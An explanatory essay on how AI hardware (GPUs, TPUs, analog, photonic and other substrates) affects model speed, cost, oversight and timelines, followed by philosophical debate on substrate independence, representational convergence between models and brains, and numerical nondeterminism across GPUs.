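# Does the hardware that AI runs on matter for its capabilities, safety and timelines?

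## What is a hardware substrate, and in what ways could it matter?

The hardware substrate of an AI system is the physical equipment that carries out its calculations. Nearly every widely used system runs on digital silicon chips. These are either graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from the American company Nvidia, or chips that cloud companies design for their own data centres, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. All of them are usually called accelerators, meaning digital chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate that GPUs account for roughly 80% of accelerator revenue. Some advanced models use other accelerators. Google has trained Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic trains and runs Claude on a cluster of about 500,000 Trainium chips.

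Some alternatives to the GPU are on the market, and others exist only in laboratories. Engineers have built chips that calculate with light, with continuously varying currents, or with brief pulses like those of nerve cells. Physicists are building quantum computers, and a few groups have connected living neurons to electrodes and trained them on simple tasks. People who seem to disagree about whether replacing the GPU with one of these would matter for AI are often thinking of different effects. Telling these effects apart requires some knowledge of what a chip does when it runs a neural network.

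### What a chip does for a neural network

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The chip stores the weights, multiplies them by the input numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums, and repeats this with the next layer of weights. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), and the output is a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each weight requires about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations to produce one token.

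Training sets the weights. The network predicts the next token in a passage of existing text, software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over what may be trillions of tokens. Inference means running the finished model with its weights fixed. The same chips can do both, but training needs far more memory. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights needs 26 gigabytes to hold its weights for inference, while training it might take 40 gigabytes for the weights, 100 gigabytes for the records used to adjust them, and around 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results.

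The memory a weight takes up depends on its numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to represent it. An 8-bit number can take 256 different values, while a 16-bit number can take 65,536. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic coarser but reduces the amount of data the chip has to store and move. Chips often mix precisions within one calculation. Google's TPUs, for example, multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running sums in 32 bits. Patel and Singh describe methods that reduce a trained model's weights to three or four bits each with very little loss of accuracy.

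### The memory bottleneck

In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described a design for an electronic computer with a processor and a separate memory that holds both the data and the program. Most computers since then have followed this design, known as the von Neumann architecture. It is flexible because loading new contents into memory lets the same machine do a different job. But it loses time and energy moving data between memory and processor, and the processor must wait whenever it calculates faster than the memory can deliver data, a problem called the memory bottleneck.

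Memory speed strongly limits how fast language models can generate text. A model with 100 billion weights of 8 bits (one byte) each takes up 100 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the hardware has to read every weight once. The H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, reads its memory at about 3.3 terabytes a second, so this takes about 30 milliseconds and the user gets at most 33 tokens a second. The arithmetic would take 0.2 milliseconds at the H100's 990 trillion operations a second. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would still need 30 milliseconds per token.

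Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, writes the general rule for a single chip as

$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where *t* is the time per token, *p* the bytes per weight, *N* the number of weights, *B* the rate at which the chip reads memory, *C* its arithmetic speed, and *b* the number of requests it processes together. The first term is the reading time and the second the arithmetic. With 16-bit weights the reading time in the example doubles to 60 milliseconds; with 4-bit weights it halves to 15.

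There is a catch in the example: an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model doesn't fit. Two chips are the bare minimum, and an operator who wants room for anything besides weights would use more. Spreading the model out actually helps with the bottleneck, because every chip reads its own share at the same time. Two chips bring the reading time down to 15 milliseconds and eight bring it just under 4. But the chips then have to exchange partial results several times in each layer, and that takes time too. Erdil approximates the delay as 2 microseconds × (√*n* − 1) per exchange for *n* chips, with four exchanges per layer. If the model has 80 layers, as the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 has, eight chips spend about 1.2 milliseconds talking to each other, for a total near 5. The total bottoms out at about 3.7 milliseconds with 21 chips. After that, each extra chip makes the tokens come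 more slowly. (Erdil calls this version of the model crude, though its predictions roughly match the speeds that commercial providers reach.)

These are minimum times, and real systems can take much longer. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, with one user at a time and fairly standard software. In the main test, the L4, a cheap card with slow memory, reached about 81% of its peak reading rate, while the H100 reached 27%. Part of the H100's shortfall came from the time the host computer needs to launch the many small programs that make up each step. When Chen removed most of that overhead, the H100 sped up by a factor of 1.26, which still left it at about a third of its peak. A model of 100 billion weights would probably come closer to the minimum time, because launch time grows with the number of programs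 and not with the amount of data each one reads.

Batching gets around much of the problem. If a chip processes many requests together, it fetches each weight once for all of them. For the H100 and the 8-bit model, the two terms in Erdil's formula become equal at about 150 requests, and up to that point extra users add almost no time. Slow weight reading has little effect on training, which uses very large batches, or on processing a user's prompt, whose tokens are all available at once. It mainly affects generation, because each new token depends on the one before. Batching is also limited by the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for each conversation, which the chip must reread for each token and cannot share between users. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, Patel and Singh calculate that a single conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 43 gigabytes of cache, compared with 140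 gigabytes for the weights.

The example also assumes a model that uses all its weights for every token, which many recent models don't do. Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. When it serves a single user, fewer weights have to be read for each token, but memory must still hold all of them.

Moving data takes energy as well as time. According to figures that Patel and Singh use, which come from an older generation of chips, fetching a number from off-chip memory takes between a hundred and a thousand times as much energy as calculating with it. Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory speed. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the rate at which they read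 memory rose 17-fold.

### CPUs, GPUs and TPUs

The central processing unit (CPU) in a laptop follows the 1945 design most closely. In the simplified account in Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, it loads values from memory and stores the result for every calculation. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units where a CPU has few, so it can do thousands of multiplications at once. This suits neural networks because most of their multiplications don't depend on each other. Each arithmetic unit still has to read its inputs from small memories on the chip and write its intermediate results back to them.

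A TPU is more specialised than a GPU. Its core is a grid of multipliers, 128 by 128 or 256 by 256, in which each multiplier passes its result straight to a neighbour. The weights load into the grid, the inputs flow across it, and the sums come out at the edge without intermediate results going to memory. This is Google's description of its own product. Current Nvidia GPUs also contain dedicated units for multiplying matrices, so the difference is smaller than the description suggests. The grid doesn't remove the memory bottleneck either, because the weights still start out in a separate memory. *How to Think About TPUs*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates a minimum of about 10 milliseconds per token for a model with 200 billion 16-bit weights on 32 TPUs, using the same division as above.

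For present purposes, a GPU is best described as a modified von Neumann machine. It keeps its programs and data in a memory separate from its arithmetic units, so it faces the same bottleneck as a CPU. The hosts of the podcast *Acquired*, quoted in The Chip Letter, a newsletter about processors, thought the GPU was special because it was not a von Neumann machine. That is reasonable if the term means a single processor that works through one instruction at a time. Many of the GPU's modifications are also used in ordinary processors. Course slides from Washington University in St. Louis list caches, separate paths for instructions and data, and small on-chip memories among the standard ways to reduce the bottleneck there.

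### The other families

Several of the alternatives are attempts to reduce the distance between memory and arithmetic. The most conservative approach stays digital and puts fast memory on the processor. A chip from the American company Groq reads its on-chip memory at about 80 terabytes a second, more than twenty times the H100's rate, but that memory holds only 230 megabytes. Patel and Singh report that a model with 70 billion weights takes around 576 of these chips. Cerebras, another American company, makes one processor out of an entire silicon wafer and fits 44 gigabytes of memory on it, enough to hold less than half of the model in the example. Ma and Patterson note that both companies later had to add external memory.

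More radical designs do the arithmetic where the weights are stored. Nerve cells work somewhat like this, with no separate memory to fetch from, and *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) uses this contrast with digital hardware to motivate new designs. Analog in-memory computing relies on two basic laws of circuits, which *Frequency Synchronization Circuit Model for Analog Vector-Matrix Multiplication in the Frequency Domain* (2026) summarises. By Ohm's law, the current through a memory cell is the voltage multiplied by the cell's conductance, and by Kirchhoff's law, the currents that meet on a wire add up. The memory circuit can therefore multiply and add without a processor.

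| Family | How it calculates | Where a model's weights sit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafer-scale | Digital arithmetic on one processor the size of a silicon wafer | In memory spread across the wafer, with external memory for larger models |
| Hard-wired | Digital circuits that implement one particular model | In the circuits, from the day of manufacture |
| Neuromorphic | Brain-like units that are active only when signals arrive | Usually beside the units that use them |
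| Analog in-memory | Currents through memory cells multiply and add | In the cells, as physical properties such as conductance |
| Photonic | Light changes as it passes through optical parts | In the settings of those parts, with electronic memory behind them |
| Quantum | Operations on qubits, which can hold superpositions of 0 and 1 | Typically in the settings of the operations, which an ordinary computer stores |
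| Living neurons | Cultured cells exchange electrical signals with electrodes | In the cells and the connections between them |

New substrates are still appearing. In September 2026, the startup Extropic published *Z1T* (2026), a family of language-model-like networks for a chip whose elements fluctuate at random. Extropic claims they are more than a hundred times as energy-efficient as GPUs. It designed the networks for the chip, so this figure doesn't measure how an existing model would perform on it.

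### Three senses of "matter"

The Canadian startup Taalas builds a small Llama model, with 8 billion weights, directly into the circuits of its HC1 chip, so the chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from memory. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports the company's figure of almost 17,000 tokens a second for one user, while an H100 that reads the same weights at 8 bits for every token could not exceed about 420. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas, as Lilly reported in *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (2026).

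The HC1 does not expand what a machine can compute. A GPU or CPU can run the same network, and so could a person with a pencil, although at one operation a second, a single token from the 100-billion-weight model would take more than 6,000 years. All digital machines with enough memory can perform the same range of calculations. Substrate independence is the claim that an ability depends on how a system is organised and not on its material. It bears on whether running the same calculation on any material would also produce everything that deserves to be called intelligence.

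Hardware affects how much energy, time and money a computation takes. A person with a pencil could in principle do any computation a GPU can, but far too slowly to be practical. By these measures, the HC1 matters a good deal, at least for people who only need a small model.

The hardware also affects how easily people can copy, inspect, change and keep track of the finished system. On a GPU the weights are a file, so anyone with access can quickly duplicate it, read every number in it, or replace it. The HC1's weights are built into the chip, so any change larger than a small add-on to the model means making a new chip, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).

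Arguments about AI capabilities draw on the first two senses. The limits of computation determine what any system could ever do. Within those limits, the time and money needed to run a system determine what people actually get. The two are easy to confuse because a difference in speed or price can look like a difference in ability. A model that reasons through 100,000 tokens before it answers needs 50 minutes at 30 milliseconds per token, and about 6 minutes at 3.7 milliseconds. Nobody would use the slower version for a conversation, though the answers might be identical.

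Timelines, meaning forecasts of when more powerful systems will arrive, depend almost entirely on cost, because cheaper calculation lets developers train larger models and run more experiments on the same budget. The limits of computation would matter only if advanced AI required something that digital chips cannot do. In that case, it would have to wait for other hardware, however much developers spent on GPUs.

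Hardware matters for safety mainly because it affects what people can do with the system. Developers study a model by reading its weights and internal signals, correct it by training it further, and go back to an earlier copy if that goes wrong. Governments can monitor the supply of advanced chips because few companies make them. New hardware could remove any of these options even if it computes nothing new and is no cheaper. Cost also affects safety, though less directly, because more people can afford to run a dangerous model if a new chip makes it ten times cheaper to run.

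## Does intelligence depend on what it is made of?

Intelligence can mean the ability to solve problems, such as proving a theorem, learning a language or finding the way home. Some people also use the word to cover consciousness, the property of there being something it is like to be the system. Disputes about what AI will be able to do concern the first meaning. If problem-solving is substrate independent, a suitably organised system made of another material could solve any problem a brain can.

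People who believe in substrate independence don't think every material is suitable. They can agree with Thagard (2022), who points out in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* that a neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow and fragile to be useful. Their claim also sets no limit on how much time or energy an intelligent system might need. Much of the disagreement is about the stronger claim that people could build such a system with the time and energy they have.

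The philosophical doctrine behind substrate independence is functionalism, which Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. On this view, creatures with very different insides could share a mental state, a possibility that philosophers call multiple realizability.

Medium independence is a stronger property than multiple realizability. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, explains the distinction, which comes from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. Removing a cork is multiply realizable because corkscrews can work in many ways, but every corkscrew has to be rigid enough to move the cork. Morse code is also medium independent, because it can be sent in flashes, beeps or pencil marks, as long as the receiver can tell short from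 long. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) summarises a common view that if the brain computes at all, its computations must be medium independent, unlike digestion.

### The argument from computation

The usual case for substrate independence starts with Alan Turing's 1936 work on what a person could calculate by following rules without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* calls a method "effective" if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps, needs nothing beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight from the person who carries it out. Long multiplication is an example.

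Turing then described an imaginary machine for such work. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what the head does next. Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, gives the table for a machine that adds two numbers, each written on the tape as a row of 1s, with a 0 between the rows. The head moves right until it reaches the 0, changes it to a 1, continues to the end of the second row and erases the last 1. For two plus three, the tape 110111 becomes 11111. The table doesn't specify what the machine is made of, and Eliasmith imagines one version in silicon and another in water pipes.

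According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. There is very little doubt about this. Alonzo Church arrived at an equivalent definition independently, and every later attempt to make the idea precise has picked out exactly the same functions. (Philosophers still disagree about whether the thesis is the kind of thing anyone could prove. Turing thought it wasn't.)

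Turing also proved that one machine, called a universal machine, can carry out the computations of any other Turing machine. It does this by following the other machine's rule table, which is written on its tape. Ordinary digital computers are universal machines apart from their limited memory, which is why they can all perform the same calculations. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Thagard quotes, concludes from this that computation is substrate independent.

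Showing that computation can produce intelligence requires two further claims. The first is that a computer can reproduce what a brain does, and the second is that doing so gives the computer the brain's abilities and not merely a description of them. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012), which had circulated since 1993, defends both.

Chalmers begins with what it takes for a physical thing to carry out a computation. Its physical states must correspond to the formal states of the computation, and they must cause one another in the way the rules require. Suppose a rule leads from state *S* and input *I* to state *S′* and output *O′*. Whenever the system is in a physical state *s* that corresponds to *S*, and receives an input *i* that corresponds to *I*, it must reliably move to a state *s′* and produce an output *o′* such that

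$$f(s') = S' \quad \text{and} \quad f(o') = O'$$

where *f* is the correspondence. This must hold for every rule, including those that the system never has occasion to use. That requirement is Chalmers's answer to John Searle, who argued that under some interpretation even a wall is running a word processor. A computation with 1,000 parts, each of which can take ten values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and the wall would need a reliable transition from every one of them.

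Chalmers calls the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts its causal topology. Many properties can be lost even when this pattern stays the same. A plane on the ground can have the same causal topology as a plane in the air, but it isn't flying. A stomach whose parts were replaced with metal wouldn't digest anything, even if the parts still affected one another as before. Chalmers argues that belief, learning and perception would be preserved, because they are defined by their causal roles. If he is right, the right kind of computation is enough for a mind, whatever carries it out, a thesis he calls computational sufficiency.

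The claim that intelligence does not depend on what it is made of rests on fewer philosophical assumptions for problem-solving than for minds in general. A program that simulates a mathematician and prints a valid proof has produced a proof, even though, as critics such as Searle object, nobody expects a simulated hurricane to be a hurricane. A program would need a body to dig a hole, but it could work out where to dig without one.

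### What the Church-Turing thesis leaves open

Chalmers's other step, the claim that a computer can reproduce what a brain does, doesn't follow from the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis is about what a person can do by rote, but the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a series of well-known authors who took it to cover all machines, or all brains. Turing's results entail that there are patterns no Turing machine can generate, such as the function that tells, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever stop. Yet Paul and Patricia Churchland, two of those quoted, wrote that his results entail that a standard digital computer can display any systematic pattern of responses whatsoever.

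A different kind of machine could, in theory, generate that function. An accelerating Turing machine performs its first operation in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on. It completes infinitely many operations in two moments, so it can run through every step of any other Turing machine and then report whether that machine stopped. Nobody knows whether the laws of physics allow such a machine. The agreement between Turing, Church and their successors doesn't answer this question, because they were all trying to define the same human activity. The blog post *The Church-Turing Fallacy* takes its title from the philosopher Jack Copeland's name for the mistake of thinking that the thesis shows the mind is computational.

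The argument therefore needs a separate premise about physics, which for Chalmers is that the low-level laws of nature are computable, as far as anyone can tell. If so, a computer could simulate each part of a brain, and hence the whole. Roger Penrose has speculated that quantum gravity is noncomputable and plays some role in thought, but Chalmers finds no evidence for this in current physical theory. Another worry is that neurons may use continuous quantities, which a digital machine can only approximate. Chalmers replies that the noise in any biological system would make such fine precision irrelevant. A digital copy might not do exactly what a brain does on a given occasion, but it would do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. The Stanford Encyclopedia is more cautious and treats it as an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions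 that a Turing machine cannot compute. Known physics supports Chalmers's premise, though a discovery could still prove it wrong.

Even with that premise, the argument only covers machines with unlimited time and memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of an effective method can take far too long in practice. It tests whether a logical formula is true in all circumstances by writing a table with a row for every combination of true and false. A formula with 100 variables needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and a machine that checked a billion billion rows a second would take about 40,000 years. This calculation is slow because of the method, and no realistic change of chip would make it practical. But a good method can also be too slow to be useful if it runs on unsuitable hardware.

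### Objections from speed and energy

Eliasmith bases a criticism of functionalism on speed. The functionalist argument is that minds are computational systems, that Turing machines can completely describe any computational system, and that the definition of a Turing machine mentions no material, so the definition of a mind must not mention any either. Eliasmith replies that "computational system" means a physical thing that computes in the first premise, but has to mean an abstract computation in the second, because a Turing machine doesn't completely describe a physical thing. For example, it leaves out how long the thing takes. Suppose two computers must decide whether something is a friend or a foe, and one takes less than a second while the other takes nearly ten minutes. They compute the same function, but if the thing is a foe, the slower computer may never finish identifying it.

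Eliasmith is right that Turing machines are too coarse a tool for comparing minds. The theorem he cites from the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov supports this less than it seems to, because in its usual form it concerns a program's length, not its running time. He also points out that a physical system fits countless Turing-machine descriptions if one can choose the level of detail, so it is hard to say which of them matters. Chalmers's requirements remove many of the accidental fits, but they don't tell a neuroscientist which level of the brain to copy. To account for speed, Eliasmith proposes limiting the time and resources that a system may use if it is to count as cognitive. That is a sensible condition, and any material that is fast enough can meet it.

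Thagard argues that substrate independence is false because information processing in the real world depends on energy, and energy depends on material substrates, so information processing depends on them too. Most of the support comes from biology. Neurons use a lot of energy, and Thagard accepts the theory that human ancestors could support larger brains about 1.5 million years ago because cooking let them get more energy from their food. Brains also have to work quickly, because an animal that takes too long to recognise food or predators dies.

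Thagard also criticises a popular thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with silicon chips, a few at a time, without any change in behaviour. He argues that the chips would be too large for the space, work on a different timescale and need a different energy supply. Artificial hearts are a discouraging precedent, because decades after surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in 1982, such devices were still only temporary replacements.

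The outline is flawed because "depends on" may not carry over from one premise to the next, as Thagard partly admits. The phrase is also ambiguous. A bridge depends on material in the sense that it must be made of something, but it doesn't depend on steel, because it can be made of stone. Thagard's evidence shows that thinking needs some physical system with enough energy, but to refute substrate independence it would have to show that only one kind of system will do. *Against functionalism*, a forum post in the form of a dialogue, similarly points out that a steel wing and a bird's wing both produce lift, despite having very different energy requirements.

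Thagard concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real-world cases, which is a milder claim than his title suggests. As a claim about which systems can get enough energy to run, it is true. He cites an estimate that a brain-sized artificial network would draw half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, about as much as a nuclear power plant produces. No animal could obtain that much power, but the AI industry might, since operators are already bringing nuclear reactors back into service for data centres, as Chirimuuta notes.

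Chirimuuta has a more careful version of the objection. A system's abilities are *practically* medium independent if some formal description of the system is both feasible to implement in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells, and detailed enough to account for all the abilities that researchers have found in the system. Adding detail makes a description more likely to account for those abilities but harder to implement. An ordinary artificial neural network is feasible to run, but it leaves out nearly all of the brain's chemistry. A description that included every molecule might leave out nothing that matters, but it would take too much computation to run.

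The argument that brains fail this test is that a system must give up capacity and use extra resources to be independent of its material. Suppose someone signals with a forearm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit. If every angle has its own meaning, the arm can carry much more, limited only by how well the observer can tell the angles apart. But the richer code depends on how an arm moves, so it is harder to transfer to a candle or a shoe. Digital computers use the first strategy. They ignore most of the physical properties of their components and use extra resources, for example on cooling, to stop those properties from interfering. Chirimuuta argues that evolution could not have sustained such waste and would have used whatever the chemistry of cells had to offer. Much of the brain's signalling does consist of local chemical reactions, which take little energy.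 The brain uses electrical pulses, which take more, mainly for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that the brain's material can affect *how* it computes without tying the computation itself to that material. Chirimuuta replies that this may be so, but is of little interest if running the computation in another material would need a data centre the size of Asia. That seems fair, but the size of the data centre is less well supported. The argument gives a reason to expect that a digital copy of the brain would need a lot of resources, but it doesn't show how many, and Chirimuuta leaves it to future work to establish whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something on a cosmic scale. The amount depends on how much detail a copy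 needs, which neuroscientists still dispute. Chirimuuta mentions a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

Chirimuuta's conclusion is about human-like general intelligence, meaning the whole set of human capacities, including consciousness, in a machine that gets them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. A machine without this kind of intelligence could still equal people at every task by doing the tasks in another way, as a pocket calculator does long division without imitating how people do it. Chirimuuta allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of processing that deserves to be called intelligence. Thagard allows that engineers might achieve full AI while ignoring how human minds work.

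After these concessions, the objections no longer rule out a digital machine with human abilities. They still give a reason to expect that some of those abilities will take a great deal of computing power to reproduce, especially any that rely on the chemistry of living cells.

### What digital AI has achieved

Existing AI systems run on digital chips and contain no living cells, so their abilities are evidence about whether intelligence depends on what it is made of. Mathematics is the clearest case. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard set of problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025.

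The FrontierMath problems have known answers, but in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus, and it implies two other central conjectures of analysis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the result, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That month OpenAI also released a proof, with a Lean version, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that problem for years, called the construction completely new.

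Digital machines found these proofs, so research mathematics does not require neurons or anything else that silicon lacks. This holds even if the machines don't really understand what they are doing. The question here is whether they can find correct proofs, and a proof that passes Lean is correct whether or not its author understood it.

The evidence is less conclusive on whether the ability to learn from little data depends on the material. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day would reach about 220 million by the age of twenty, while a language model may train on trillions of tokens. Chirimuuta thinks this difference is unsurprising, because the way brains learn depends on chemical processes that artificial networks leave out. Digital networks may also just need better training methods. We can't tell from performance alone which explanation is right, because brains and artificial networks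 differ in both their material and how they learn.

Physical skill is another gap, with obvious causes other than the chip. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that robots are expensive and slow, which limits the amount and variety of data from which a model can learn to control them. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so their success, even in mathematics, shows that silicon can acquire and extend human abilities, but not that it could have developed those abilities if brains hadn't done so first.

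### Do networks and brains represent the world alike?

Two systems can give the same answers and have little in common inside, so some researchers compare their insides directly. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of different models converge as the models become more capable, even if one model has learned only from images and another only from text. They think the models are all approaching the same statistical picture of reality, and they named the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind appearances. If the world causes this convergence, brains should develop similar representations too, and what they are made of should make little difference.

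To test the hypothesis, they used pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model the captions. For each pair *i*, they found the *k* nearest neighbours of the picture according to the vision model, and of the caption according to the language model, and calculated the share that the two sets have in common:

$$s_i = \frac{|\,\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{picture}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{caption}}(i)\,|}{k}$$

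The score is an average over all pairs and lies between 0 and 1. With 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10, randomly chosen neighbours would give a score of about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more closely than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot still to explain.

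Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) make a good case in *Back into Plato's Cave* that vision and language models represent items similarly only in broad terms. In a set of 1,024 items, an item may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because the set contains nothing closer. When the same queries were compared against 15 million items, one pair of models' agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Some fall was to be expected, because agreement on ten items is much less likely among 15 million. However, agreement between two vision models, or two language models, fell far less under the same change. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable when the comparison used the nearest 1% of the set instead of the nearest ten items. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

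The same study tested the prediction that better language models would align more closely with vision. Across 55 language models, the trend levelled off for recent models when the researchers measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests. It partly continued when they used two measures closer to plain text prediction. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to between 100 and 250 words.

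Other critics have focused on the statistics. Larger models tend to get higher similarity scores whether or not they have more in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores for shuffled data, a method summarised in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely vanished from measures of overall structure but remained in measures of which items are neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction can make the trend vanish if researchers apply it to the best match among all the layers of the two models. On that view, overall convergence is still an open question.

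For every word, a model has an internal direction that makes it more likely to produce that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps these directions from one model onto those of another, even for words it was not fitted on. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of an image, the second model reported a different object in that region. This is stronger evidence of shared representations than a similarity score, because a direction from one model changed what the other reported.

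However, these networks all run on digital chips, so the experiments show how much depends on training data and network design, not on the substrate. The material can't explain the disagreements between vision and language, and the agreements don't show that the material is irrelevant. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers favour designs that suit the hardware they have, which could make models resemble one another for reasons unrelated to reality.

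Comparing AI models with people and brains does vary the material, but these comparisons are less exact. Artificial and biological vision systems both commonly have units in their early stages that respond to edges at particular angles. Huh and colleagues also reproduced an earlier finding that, in models that have only seen text, the distances between colour words closely resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models share distinctions of meaning that match human judgments. It also describes earlier work in which a vision model learned to turn images into a language model's sentence representations, and then predicted patterns in brain scans better than those sentence representations did.

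*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses brains to test the Platonic hypothesis. If scale, competence and training all push models towards a representation that brains share, each should predict a closer match with brain activity. Such a correlation would be informative, but each point in a typical brain scan combines the activity of a great many neurons, so the scan could miss the kind of fine-grained disagreement that Koepke and colleagues found between vision and language models.

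A mismatch between the internal representations of networks and brains would be only weak evidence against substrate independence. Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks behave alike even though their internal representations don't align. If a network and a brain reach the same answers through different processes, the ability to reach those answers doesn't depend on a particular process.

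### Consciousness

A machine could have every ability discussed so far and still not be conscious. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, identifies consciousness with a particular kind of cause-and-effect structure in a physical system. Two machines can run the same program and differ in this structure. According to the theory, a conventional digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it fully simulated a human brain and was just as intelligent. Chalmers argues for the opposite conclusion with another thought experiment. Suppose a silicon circuit does exactly the same job as one part of a person's brain, and a switch passes control back and forth between the circuit and the neurons. If consciousness depended on the material, flipping the switch might change the person's experience of a tomato from red to blue. Yet the person couldn't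 notice, because every thought, reaction and ability would stay the same. Chalmers finds this absurd, while a supporter of integrated information theory has to accept that it could happen.

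## Does a model behave the same on different digital chips?

The same model weights often give different answers on two GPUs from the same manufacturer, usually because of rounding. This happens even when the prompt is identical and the software always picks the most likely next token (a setting called greedy decoding).

### Rounding and near-ties

Many language models run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which is coarse. Just above 1, the only numbers it can represent are 1, 1.0078, 1.0156 and so on, in steps of 1/128. A chip that adds in this format has to round each result to the nearest step, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

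$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 \rightarrow 1.0078$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1 + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1$$

In the first line, the two small numbers add up to slightly more than half a step, so the chip rounds up. In the second, it adds 0.0016 first and rounds it away, then does the same with 0.0027. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same total here, but the order can still change the total slightly for other numbers, such as 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

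Keeping the running sums in 32 bits, as TPUs do, makes the differences much smaller. But chips usually round the results back to 16 bits before the next layer, and a tiny difference can change which way a number rounds.

Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits the sum into pieces, works on them at the same time and combines the results. How it splits the sum depends on the chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let software pick the fastest settings for nine typical calculations on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The software picked the same settings on every GPU for only three of the nine calculations. Nvidia's matrix units also behave differently between generations, and Nvidia doesn't document how they round internally. Even on a single GPU, the order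 of the additions can change with the size of the batch, so the answer to one user may depend on how many other people are using the chip. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), this is the most common source of numerical noise.

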